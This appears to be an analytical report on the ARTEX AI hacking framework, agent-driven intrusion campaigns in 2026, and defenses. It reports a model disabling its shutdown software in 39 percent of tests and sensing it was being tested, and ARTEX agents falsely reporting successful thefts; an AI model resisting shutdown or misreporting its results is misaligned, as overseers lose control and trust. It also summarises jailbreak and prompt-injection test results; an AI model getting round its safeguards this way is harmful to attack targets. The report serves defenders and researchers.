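In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Part of it tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers when it would otherwise refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI's summary gives no separate figure for hacking.

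The comparison may not have been entirely even. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI ran the models from local weights, not through the companies' services. That cannot be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI used those two through their makers' services, the makers' filters may have blocked some requests, while R1-0528 had only its training to make it refuse. This probably explains only part of such a large difference.

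In *Security Stress Test*, the AI safety organization FAR.AI tested the newer V4 Pro with high-risk requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4 Pro refused every direct request. The researchers then used three methods to get around its safeguards and succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every subject. The model remained almost as good at coding when its safeguards were bypassed.

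These results are less relevant to ARTEX than the percentages suggest, because the testers' requests were openly harmful. An ARTEX worker is more likely to ask how a login page handles a malformed request, which is an ordinary question in an authorized test, so many attackers may never need a jailbreak. A test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is closer to ARTEX's situation. The Next Web cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's safeguards and security performance as "mixed", so the result may depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

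The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran the most recent test, a set of 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. Vapor Panda could have used this model, which DeepSeek released on October 17, the day CrowdStrike first saw the campaign. AsiaOne reports that the model behaved more safely than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including access to potentially dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

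Fangcun studied whether an agent goes beyond its instructions, but Vapor Panda's agents were following theirs. Fangcun's results therefore do not show how often V4.1 Flash refuses to help with hacking, and CAISI and FAR.AI tested other models. As a result, the FBI's claim of a "lack of observable guardrails" depends mainly on the records of attackers, who had reason to keep using whatever worked.

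CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task. Defenders could use this weakness by planting text on their servers that leads an attacking agent away from real data, since the agent reads whatever the server sends back. It is not known whether this would work on the newer Flash models.

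### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

Providers of closed models can keep an ability from attackers only until open-weight models gain it. In an entry listed in its *Open-weight models* on October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Other estimates are similar.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Open-weight models trail by |
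|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seems to be shrinking. Epoch AI calculates the general gap from an index that combines many tests, and its two figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on other work.

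A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in performance. CAISI gave several models 285 difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32 percent from a subset of the exercises. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent on a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

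This gap probably protected few of Vapor Panda's targets. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best open-weight models of October 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. Half a year before those closed models, GTG-1002 had already used Claude to break into several organizations. DeepSeek's Flash models are built to be cheap and may be weaker than the best open-weight models, but the intrusions CrowdStrike described relied on well-known weaknesses. An agent can recognize an unsigned login statement without being able to solve the hardest exercises in CAISI's test.

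The gap matters more for flaws that users cannot yet patch, and open-weight models have started to exploit some of those too. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Software makers can reduce this risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

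### The dispute over stricter controls

Supporters of stricter controls want providers to refuse more hacking requests and to check who their customers are. In Check Point's case, Opus 5.5's refusals deprived an attacker of a strong model, but the attacker carried on with others. The best American model scored 39 percentage points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's exercises, so an attacker who has to switch models may succeed less often against well-defended targets.

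Customer checks might also slow the improvement of open-weight models. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and three other Chinese companies of using large numbers of answers from American models to train their own. If so, the models that attackers now download got some of their ability through accounts that American providers could have closed.

The main objection is that attackers will use open-weight models instead. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied it to Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected organizations. He agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which he read as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. Uren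 is right that restrictions cannot do this permanently, but the debate is not moot, because a delay of six months gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the stronger model first. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a narrower gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Another objection is that safeguards hinder honest testers. A consultant hired by the fisheries ministry to test its security sends a model the same requests as an attacker and gives the same explanation. If the model refuses both, the ministry gets a worse test, while the attacker switches to DeepSeek. A provider could ask for proof, such as a contract or membership of a scheme like Britain's CHECK, but that would suit established testing companies better than a volunteer or the ministry's only administrator checking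 her own server.

Moonshot similarly argues that open-weight models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company still removed hacking-related data from the training of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

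This approach has an advantage over refusals, because removing a model's refusals does not teach it what it never learned. But Vapor Panda's agents also needed general skills, such as reading error messages and searching mail for VPN settings, and Moonshot could hardly remove those without making the model much less useful to everyone else. The consultant at the fisheries ministry would also get a weaker assistant, and she would have no way to prove that she deserves a better one.

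In October, China's government published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Export controls apply only to what leaves the country, so they would do little to stop a group working from inside China.

Stricter controls by American providers could have affected Vapor Panda's use of its second model, if that model was American, but not its use of the main one. If DeepSeek was hosting the main model, it could have made the campaign harder by closing accounts, which would have forced the operator to rent hardware or find another host. A state-linked group could afford that, but it would be a more serious obstacle for a criminal who had planned to spend a few hundred dollars.

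## The tool's removal, its spread and what other investigators found, October to December 2026

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, also tried to keep the tool away from attackers by removing it from GitHub on October 8, one day after CrowdStrike reported the attacks on South Korean banks. Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the developer denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". ARTEX would become closed source, with its code no longer public, and Autumn-27 would stop updating it.

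The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) places the removal after security companies linked ARTEX to state-aligned attackers. This seems wrong, because Microsoft did not publish its findings on Storm-0940 until October 21. The developer was apparently reacting to a case that looked like ordinary crime.

Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the removal. Taking down a download page does not stop copies already running on an attacker's own server, so the removal could have hindered the group only if it did not yet have a copy. Even then, the group could easily have found one.

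### Copies, a translation and a paid edition

ARTEX's licence lets anyone fork the project, which means copying it and developing the copy further. The licence's permissions are irrevocable for people who follow its terms, so Autumn-27 could keep future versions private but could not legally take back those already released.

An English translation appeared on the day of the removal. By November 24, it had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks. The original project had an estimated one-tenth as many stars, roughly, after ten weeks. The Hacker News reports that people were forking the translation about once every two minutes on November 20. Forking takes a click or two, so many of these copies are probably idle, but removing the tool completely would mean removing them too.

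The FBI also lists archived copies, country-specific versions and a commercial edition. The Hacker News counts the commercial edition among the renamed forks, so the seller may be someone other than Autumn-27. The licence allows people to sell a fork if buyers can get the source code.

Cox spoke to several people who were offering ARTEX for public download. The code "is already copied everywhere", as his title says, but that is a weak excuse for distributing more copies, because the translation was also a copy and it attracted far more interest than the original.

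Unofficial copies are risky for the people who install them. One circulating in November contained a backdoor, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). If a tester at the fisheries ministry used such a copy, a stranger could read every weakness and password her agents found. She would be safer running a maintained tool, from a supplier she can hold responsible, on a machine that holds nothing else.

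### Counting the consoles

Many operators leave the ARTEX console open to the internet, although they can keep it on a private network. Scanners can recognize the console by its favicon, the small icon that a browser shows in a tab. According to The Hacker News, every build has the same favicon, including the translation and the renamed forks.

On November 5, Censys reported 1,465 machines with an exposed console. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines. Each block could come from one customer or one hosting company's ready-made setup. The other 815 or so installations look distinct.

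Check Point published its own count the same day. It found 2,557 systems that were hosting or had hosted a console, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 probably comes from this count.

The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet every day and shares the results with network owners for free. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports around 4,200 exposed installations across 15 frameworks on November 23. ARTEX made up about 70 percent of the installations on most days, which would be roughly 2,900 on that date.

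The security company Intezer reported the highest count. It searched stored scans from June 1 to November 24 and found consoles at 8,427 internet addresses. At 7,596 of these, the console first appeared after the removal. The Hacker News summarized the research on December 4.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Machines with an exposed console, early November | 1,465 |
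| Poireault | The same machines without the two identical blocks | about 815 |
| Check Point | Systems hosting a console in early November | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Systems hosting a console then or earlier | 2,557 |
| Shadowserver | ARTEX's estimated share of the scan of November 23 | roughly 2,900 |
| The Hacker News | Addresses with a console in the week to November 24 | about 4,200 |
| The Hacker News | All addresses with a console since June 1 | 8,427 |

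The counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days, so the six-month total of 8,427 includes thousands that no longer exist. It also includes a console again each time the console moved to a new address. If the ministry's tester rented a different server every week for a month, she would add four to that total but at most one to Shadowserver's daily scan.

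Shadowserver's and Intezer's counts are both 4,200 by coincidence. Shadowserver's is a one-day total for 15 frameworks, while Intezer's is a one-week total for ARTEX and its forks. The figures are compatible because a week of scans also finds consoles that were online for only a day or two.

The early November counts and Shadowserver's scan suggest that the number of live ARTEX consoles nearly doubled within the month. The exact growth is uncertain because scanning methods differ, but Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre also found that the number of AI agents accessible from the internet had "almost doubled" since October.

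### Whether the removal helped ARTEX spread

The Hacker News writes that ARTEX spread faster after its removal, which was supposed to slow it down. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

Most of the 831 consoles that appeared before October 8 must therefore date from September and the first days of October. That works out to around 145 a week, so the number was already growing quickly while the original was still available. The number then grew about eightfold, but during those weeks reports from CrowdStrike and Microsoft also made ARTEX's capabilities known to a much larger audience, and the translation made it easier to use for people who do not read Chinese. The removal may have drawn some extra attention, but there is no good evidence that ARTEX would have spread less if Autumn-27 had left it online.

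Among consoles with a readable title, 80 percent were in Chinese, 19 percent in English and about 1 percent in Korean. Coker described the interface as English by default, so he was probably describing the translation rather than the original. A console's language shows which version somebody installed, and a Chinese speaker can install the English one.

### Why a console is not an attack

Many of the exposed consoles belong to researchers and companies' own testing teams. Others probably belong to people who read about ARTEX, installed it and never gave it a target. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* calls around 1,500 installations malicious, but also reports Censys's warning that not all of them are. The headline is also misleading, because an exposed console is a running installation, not a leaked copy of the software.

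Censys found at least one other program that it classifies as a threat on 155 of the 1,465 machines, or 10.6 percent. Some were running remote-control tools that attackers often use, such as Cobalt Strike and VShell, and 70 were running CyberStrikeAI. The 155 machines are more suspicious than the rest, but not all of them belong to attackers. Testers use some of these programs too, and Censys's list of threats includes ScopeSentry, the mapping program by ARTEX's own developer.

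Shadowserver also runs honeypots, the decoy machines described earlier. Between November 9 and 23, they received traffic from just over 80 addresses that were running AI attack frameworks, about 2 percent of the number exposed on November 23.

The share of consoles used for attacks is probably much higher than 2 percent. An agent attacking a particular bank has no reason to contact Shadowserver's decoys, and an operator can route the attack traffic through other addresses so that the console's own address never appears in the victim's logs. The number of consoles also doesn't indicate the number of victims. Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organizations from a single controller, which would add one to any of these counts, or nothing if it wasn't scanned while it was exposed.

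### Inside other operators' servers

The ten open databases that Check Point found are the best evidence of how other people used ARTEX. In many cases the operators set a goal and then did little more than check on progress. Some asked whether the agents had got into a target yet and occasionally changed the priorities.

In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 objectives and sent no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 for each objective, and reported 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. Gibson reports that the agents sometimes took a successful response from an API, the interface through which programs exchange requests, to mean that a theft had succeeded. Such a response may mean only that the server received and understood the request. An agent could have avoided the mistake by checking whether any money had arrived.

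Check Point saw the agents exploit exposed databases, cloud credentials and flaws that let outsiders run commands. In one case the agents, on their own, found and carried out a supply chain attack, which compromises a supplier to reach its customers. They seem to have been better at getting into systems than at making money from that access. Owners can prevent most of this by taking databases off the public internet, replacing exposed credentials and installing patches promptly.

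Most of the campaigns Check Point saw were opportunistic. The targets included cryptocurrency exchanges, payment companies, gambling sites and gray-market services that sign iPhone apps so people can install them outside Apple's App Store. Some operators wanted to steal signing certificates, some wanted players' accounts, and others wanted to take gambling sites offline.

These findings make it more plausible that Vapor Panda's agents also worked alone for long periods, at least on the less important targets. They don't show that the group was as passive as the cryptocurrency thief. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's mail has more reason to step in than a thief who can take money from any exchange. The ten operators also left their databases open, and may have supervised their agents just as carelessly.

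Some of the roughly 140 organizations that CrowdStrike believes Vapor Panda compromised may not have been breached. ARTEX's verification functions did not stop its agents from reporting thefts of money that had not happened, so the functions may also have missed some failed break-ins that Vapor Panda's agents recorded as successes.

Findings from Check Point and Censys also make it easier to believe that CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's files. The group left its server open now and then, which was a common mistake. Censys found 32 ARTEX machines with folders open to anyone, one of which exposed the operator's entire home directory. According to TechRadar, the folders of the attacker in the South Korean case had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its report.

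### Who else used ARTEX

Cisco Talos finds that ARTEX's users are largely groups with ties to China and criminals seeking money. Talos relied partly on other companies' reports, so its finding is not entirely independent of CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's. Cox, citing three investigations by the security company Darktrace, also reports that the users appear to include Chinese hackers who break into organizations for espionage. Vapor Panda therefore does not seem to be an isolated case.

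Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Storm-0940, Salt Typhoon and two that Microsoft links to North Korea. Vapor Panda has a weak link to Salt Typhoon through Earth Estries, but using the same free tool does not strengthen that link.

Microsoft found that the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, such as scanning networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. This matches CrowdStrike's view that ARTEX let Vapor Panda do its usual work on a larger scale. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found attackers' agents using standard tools in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, which supports Adam Meyers's remark that only the speed and scale were unfamiliar.

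The speed varies a lot, however. Huntress's *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour. That is almost seven times CrowdStrike's upper figure for human attackers, 40 an hour, but less than a fifth of the 1,500 that Meyers said ARTEX could exceed. Huntress's and Meyers's figures are compatible if Meyers was counting all the commands from one controller, because six simultaneous intrusions at Huntress's rate would produce more than 1,600 an hour.

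*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one attack from both the attacker's and the victim's side, which was possible because the operator's logs had leaked. Comparing the two sides of Vapor Panda's attacks in the same way would help to settle how many of its probable compromises were real.

### CyberStrikeAI

In the campaign against educational institutions that Kaspersky described, the operators also spoke Chinese. A language model on their own server planned the steps and sent commands to an implant, a small program on the victim's machine that carried out the commands and contained no AI.

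Zorz reports that the attackers took three to four days after installing the agent to gain control of domain administrators' accounts. The stages that Zorz describes add up to about six hours of work, so the agent may have been idle for most of the three to four days. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers restarted their server mostly during business hours, which suggests that a person working normal hours was running the operation and that the agent may often have been waiting for that person.

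In this case people made the initial break-in, whereas Vapor Panda's agents often looked for the way in as well. The institutions' best opportunity to detect the intruders was in the two weeks between the break-in and the agent's arrival, when checking the database server for unusual logins might have revealed them. The institutions could also have made the last step harder by letting domain administrators log in only on a few dedicated machines, because attackers who control a computer can often collect the passwords of anyone who has logged in on it.

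The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. About two months later, it ended the open-source version because of the attacks and said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). By then, the project had more than 1,300 forks, and some independent ones are still available. ThreatBook could only advise people to question whether the remaining copies were safe.

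The project's page had told users to test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. This advice was useful for inexperienced testers but was unlikely to deter anyone who intended to break into systems.

### From 45 attacks in September to 126 in October

CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with two days left in the month. Kapko describes this as almost threefold growth from month to month. That is accurate for these two months, but two months of data are too few to establish a trend.

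Some of the increase could come from better detection. In September, an analyst who saw a burst of fast, varied login attempts might have attributed it to a script. By late October, CrowdStrike had read the transcripts of two campaigns and was much better able to recognize an agent's work. If it used that knowledge to count the October attacks but did not recheck its September records, the September figure would be too low. CrowdStrike has not published its criteria or said whether it applied them to both months.

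Intezer's count of consoles avoids this problem because the researchers searched for the same icon in stored scans from the whole period, so they had the same chance of finding a console in September as in October. The number of new consoles rose about eightfold after the removal. The count covers installations, not attacks, but it would be odd if attacks had stayed the same while installations grew that much.

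McCarthy and Ramati of the cloud security company Wiz also reported an increase, writing on November 23 of "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents over the preceding weeks. The same question about detection applies to their report, and both companies sell protection against these attacks, so the console data is stronger evidence. Most of the increase is probably real, though attacks could easily have grown by a factor of two or five instead of three.

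More attacks by agents also do not necessarily mean more attacks overall. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda were breaking into networks long before ARTEX existed, and some of the 126 attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out by hand. CrowdStrike's annual count of intrusions had grown by only about 4 percent, but it covered the year to June, before ARTEX came out. The next count should show whether agents have added to the total.

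### The argument over publishing such tools

The main argument for publishing tools like ARTEX is that defenders need them. Shadowserver notes that security teams use these frameworks to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The fisheries ministry might not be able to afford a professional test every year, but its administrator could run a free tool every month and find the forgotten permit portal before an attacker does. If such tools were kept private, the most capable attackers would still have them, since GTG-1002 and the operators of Hephaestus built their own.

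Publication also helps investigators, who can install a public tool, learn what traces it leaves and search for them. They have much less information about an attacker's private framework. The security company ReversingLabs has analysed 184 operators' builds from 11 forks of ARTEX, according to The Hacker News. Investigators could count the consoles only because the builds share an icon.

The argument against publication is that attackers benefit sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a new tool on the day it comes out and needs to find only one weakness. A ministry's administrator has to find time to run it, understand the results, and get someone to fix an application that a contractor may have written years ago. Attackers can also use the tool against organizations that never install it. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, within weeks of its release.

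A developer who withdraws a tool can do very little to stop copies from spreading. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX within a day of the first public report, but thousands of new consoles still appeared. ThreatBook had a company's resources and could not remove the forks either. Withdrawal deprives users of the original developer's updates and leaves them with copies they have less reason to trust, but volunteers have continued to maintain some forks of ARTEX.

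A developer therefore has to decide before the first release who can have the tool. One option is to sell it only after checking a customer's identity and purpose. Such checks failed to keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, but investigators could treat a pirated copy as evidence of bad intent. They cannot do that with ARTEX, because an honest tester and a thief can both have a legal copy. Customer checks would also exclude many small organizations, as they would with language models.

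Another option is to publish the parts of a tool that find weaknesses and withhold the parts that exploit them. The ministry's administrator mainly needs to know that her portal is vulnerable, and she can fix it without being shown how to steal the records. But a test that stops at possible weaknesses produces more false alarms, and a capable language model can often write the withheld parts. Vapor Panda could probably have written them itself. Withholding them would have done more to delay the operators in Check Point's databases, most of whom seem to have relied on ARTEX to do the work.

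## Government warnings and defenses, November and December 2026

Because nobody could recall the copies of ARTEX already in circulation, governments mostly advised likely targets on how to protect themselves. An early example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) on AI agents, appeared on October 25, four days before CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda.

### The FBI's notice of November 13

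The FBI wrote its November notice for security staff. Its main addition is a table that sorts the ARTEX attackers' actions by MITRE's categories, so defenders can go through an intrusion step by step. In one entry, agents with stolen cloud credentials quickly learned what the credentials allowed by using a dry-run option, which checks whether the provider would permit an action without performing it. Organizations can limit each credential to a few permissions and set an alert for bursts of these checks.

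Much of the FBI notice comes from company reports, and most of its claims have footnotes. The same footnote supports the number of ConnectWise tenants and the finding that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. Both figures had appeared in Microsoft's October report. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) and *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (ABC News, 2026) attribute the three-hour figure to the FBI, so a reader could easily mistake one company's observation for separate findings by the company and the FBI.

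The FBI notice lists the South Korean bank and ConnectWise campaigns as notable, but not Vapor Panda's. Its table still includes the group's methods, such as unsigned login statements, an administrator's pass forged with old keys, and a search for Windows machines without CrowdStrike Falcon. CrowdStrike had described all three two weeks earlier, and the FBI probably took them from CrowdStrike, so the notice is not independent evidence for the company's account.

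The FBI writes "super intelligence (SI)" where most people write "AI". Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, describes this as the label American agencies now use. The FBI applies the term to agents running on ordinary commercial models, although superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability.

An FBI official also told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to that week's technology outages, including the trouble on the NSA's internal network.

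### Agencies with cases of their own

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for more than 90 EU bodies, published its alert in November, according to Lazzaroni. In the alert's two-sentence summary, CERT-EU reported that it had observed several attackers using ARTEX, without naming them. It added that ARTEX exploits misconfigurations as well as ordinary software flaws. An organization that only installs patches would therefore remain exposed to attacks through misconfigurations, such as a password left in a public file.

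Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that the Commission detected an attack on October 22, and cites a POLITICO report that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX. The date falls within the 11-day campaign, but several groups were using ARTEX by then, so the overlap in date and tool is weak evidence of a connection to Vapor Panda.

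A week after the FBI's notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) reported that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organizations for several months. The centre has not attributed this activity to any group. It associated about 46 percent of the AI attack infrastructure it found worldwide with ARTEX, 28 percent with CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent with PentAGI. A defense that recognized only ARTEX would miss about half of that infrastructure.

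CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30, draws on the agency's response to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert does not identify any attackers.

### The FBI's announcement of December 5

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extends the warning to all tools of this kind, calling ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" toward largely automated attacks. The campaigns it describes had run since at least October, and their targets included governments and law enforcement.

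This time the FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports from victims or others, at least for the signs that distinguish ARTEX from similar tools. The announcement lists 102 internet addresses and describes scripts on the attackers' servers for testing logins and spraying passwords. It is therefore better evidence than the November notice that the problem extends beyond the companies' cases. But its account of the attacks names neither Vapor Panda nor any victim, so it can't help establish how many organizations that group compromised.

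### Which step each defense blocks

Changing old keys and passwords stops attackers from using stolen ones to gain initial access, as it would have at the Greek government entity. The disruption is minor. If the fisheries ministry replaces its mail server's key, genuine login passes also stop working, so all staff have to log in again.

The FBI recommends that programs use credentials that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. An attacker who finds one in a two-year-old leak cannot use it because it has expired. If an attacker steals one while it is still valid, they may have an hour to use it, which is enough for agents to run hundreds of commands, but the narrow permissions limit the damage.

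Removing forgotten internet-facing systems works earlier, because it leaves less for the agents to find during reconnaissance. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues for "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach to what people need for their work. He points out that it is practical for agents to read even a small organization's old source code and archived copies of its website. After switching off its old permit portal, the ministry may therefore also have to change any passwords that appear in archived pages and still work on other systems.

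Stronger sign-in checks stop attackers from getting in with just a guessed or leaked password. CISA recommends a second factor that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, which works only with the genuine website, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. It also recommends disabling older login methods, many of which accept a password and cannot require a second factor. Disabling them is more urgent against agents, which are more likely than a person to try every login method and find the one without the extra check.

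Endpoint sensors act after the agents have got in, when they try to reach other machines and gain higher permissions. The FBI's November table records four methods they used to try to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts. Endpoint protection blocked these attempts. But Vapor Panda's agents looked for machines without sensors, so a ministry that protects 90 percent of its computers still leaves 10 percent they can work from. Some devices, such as firewalls, often can't run a sensor. Dividing the network into segments, as CISA advises, helps there because an intruder on the firewall then can't automatically reach the file server.

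Limiting the permissions of cloud application identities mainly stops intruders from gaining more privileges and keeping their access. The ministry's backup program has to read every mailbox, but it does not need permission to change administrators' roles or add credentials to other applications, which is how Storm-0940 kept its access. Without those permissions, a thief would probably lose access when the program's maker replaced the stolen credential.

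Prompt patching also blocks initial access. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX on a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program for storing source code. ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes, using roughly €2 of AI computing time. That time excludes identifying the GitLab version, which ARTEX had struggled to do. The test also used just one model and two targets, both on isolated machines with nobody defending them. It shows that an unpatched server can be cheap to attack, but it is a poor guide to how long a real intrusion takes.

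### Three hours to get in, four to read the alert

Suppose agents start attacking the fisheries ministry at 1 p.m. and get into an administrator's account at 4 p.m. Their noisy activity triggers the first alert at 1:10, but the ministry's security team takes four hours to review an alert. The team finishes at 5:10, when the agents have had the account for 70 minutes. Even if the alert had appeared immediately, the review would have ended at 5 p.m., an hour too late.

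Roth points out that even when an alert arrives within seconds, someone may still need an hour to decide whether to take a production system offline, and the table includes that hour.

| What the ministry changes | Agents reach the administrator's account | Ministry cuts them off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4:00 | 6:10 |
| Reviews alerts in two hours | 4:00 | 4:10 |
| Reviews in two hours and closes the easiest route, which costs the agents an hour | 5:00 | 4:10 |
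| Suspends the affected account automatically | Not through this account | 1:10 |

Basic security can help even when it doesn't keep the agents out, because each detour gives the team more time. Other intrusions may take much more or less than three hours.

In September, an attacker who was probably using ARTEX broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. According to YAC News, monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, but a volunteer first looked at it more than seven hours later. The agent reportedly had administrator rights after 12 minutes, so even an immediate response to the alert would have come too late to prevent that. It could still have prevented much of what followed, because the attacker stayed in the network for more than a day.

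The FBI proposes automatic containment, in which software revokes a compromised credential or isolates a machine as soon as it detects an attack, and staff review the decision afterwards. This blocks the attacker's next step, whether that is gaining privileges, spreading to other machines or exfiltrating data. CISA proposes that organizations name people who may carry out containment measures that managers have already approved and staff have tested. In the example, CISA's proposal would save the hour spent deciding but not the four hours spent on review.

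Containment can itself disrupt work. A false alarm at the ministry could lock a clerk out of her account until somebody reviewed it, and an attacker who worked out the rules could set off alarms on purpose to lock out staff. The European Commission took several services offline as a precaution, and the attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Markovic (2026), in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, describes a government preparing the public for similar disruption. It makes sense to automate small, reversible steps first, such as ending one account's sessions, and to have a person decide whether to switch off the permit portal.

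Organizations that are attacked may not get outside help in time. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that incident response firms were at capacity in mid-November.

### Why agents are noisy and how they could become quieter

Agents leave many traces because each attempt takes them almost no effort. A careful human intruder may study a login page and make only two attempts, since every failure risks discovery, while an agent changes a failed request and sends it again within seconds as other workers test other systems. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found credentials as common signs of an agent. Arete, a company that investigates intrusions, has seen accounts created in rapid succession and repeated probing of APIs, and considers both useful early warnings.

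ARTEX also leaves more specific traces, because many operators run the same program with its default settings. The word "artex" can appear in file names or in the user agent, a label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. Huntress found ARTEX's internal task identifiers in the attackers' activity, which the agents may have copied from their instructions. At the Dutch institute, the attacker created an account with "artex" in its name and left numbered files in the tool's format.

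Attackers can easily change most of this. The sender chooses the user agent, and the website cannot verify it. The FBI warns that after the first scan, attackers may replace it with words such as "authorized" or "security-scan", combined with the victim's domain name. An administrator at the fisheries ministry could mistake the scan for the penetration test her manager ordered, unless she checks it against the dates and addresses the testers gave her. Since the source code is public, attackers can also change the default names in their own copies.

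The 102 addresses will also become less useful as cloud companies reassign them. An address that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December. The FBI recommends checking each address against current information before blocking it. The list is more useful for searching old logs, where a match from the right period could reveal an unnoticed intrusion.

Speed is harder to disguise, because an attacker who slows down gives up part of the advantage. However, an operator could limit the agents to 40 commands an hour at each victim, the upper figure CrowdStrike gives for human attackers, and still run nearly 1,500 commands an hour by attacking 37 organizations at once. Each victim would see an intruder working at human speed. Britain's NCSC considers noise a weakness of today's tools and warns that future ones may be built to prioritize stealth, so alerts based on speed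 alone could stop working.

### Whether defenders need AI of their own

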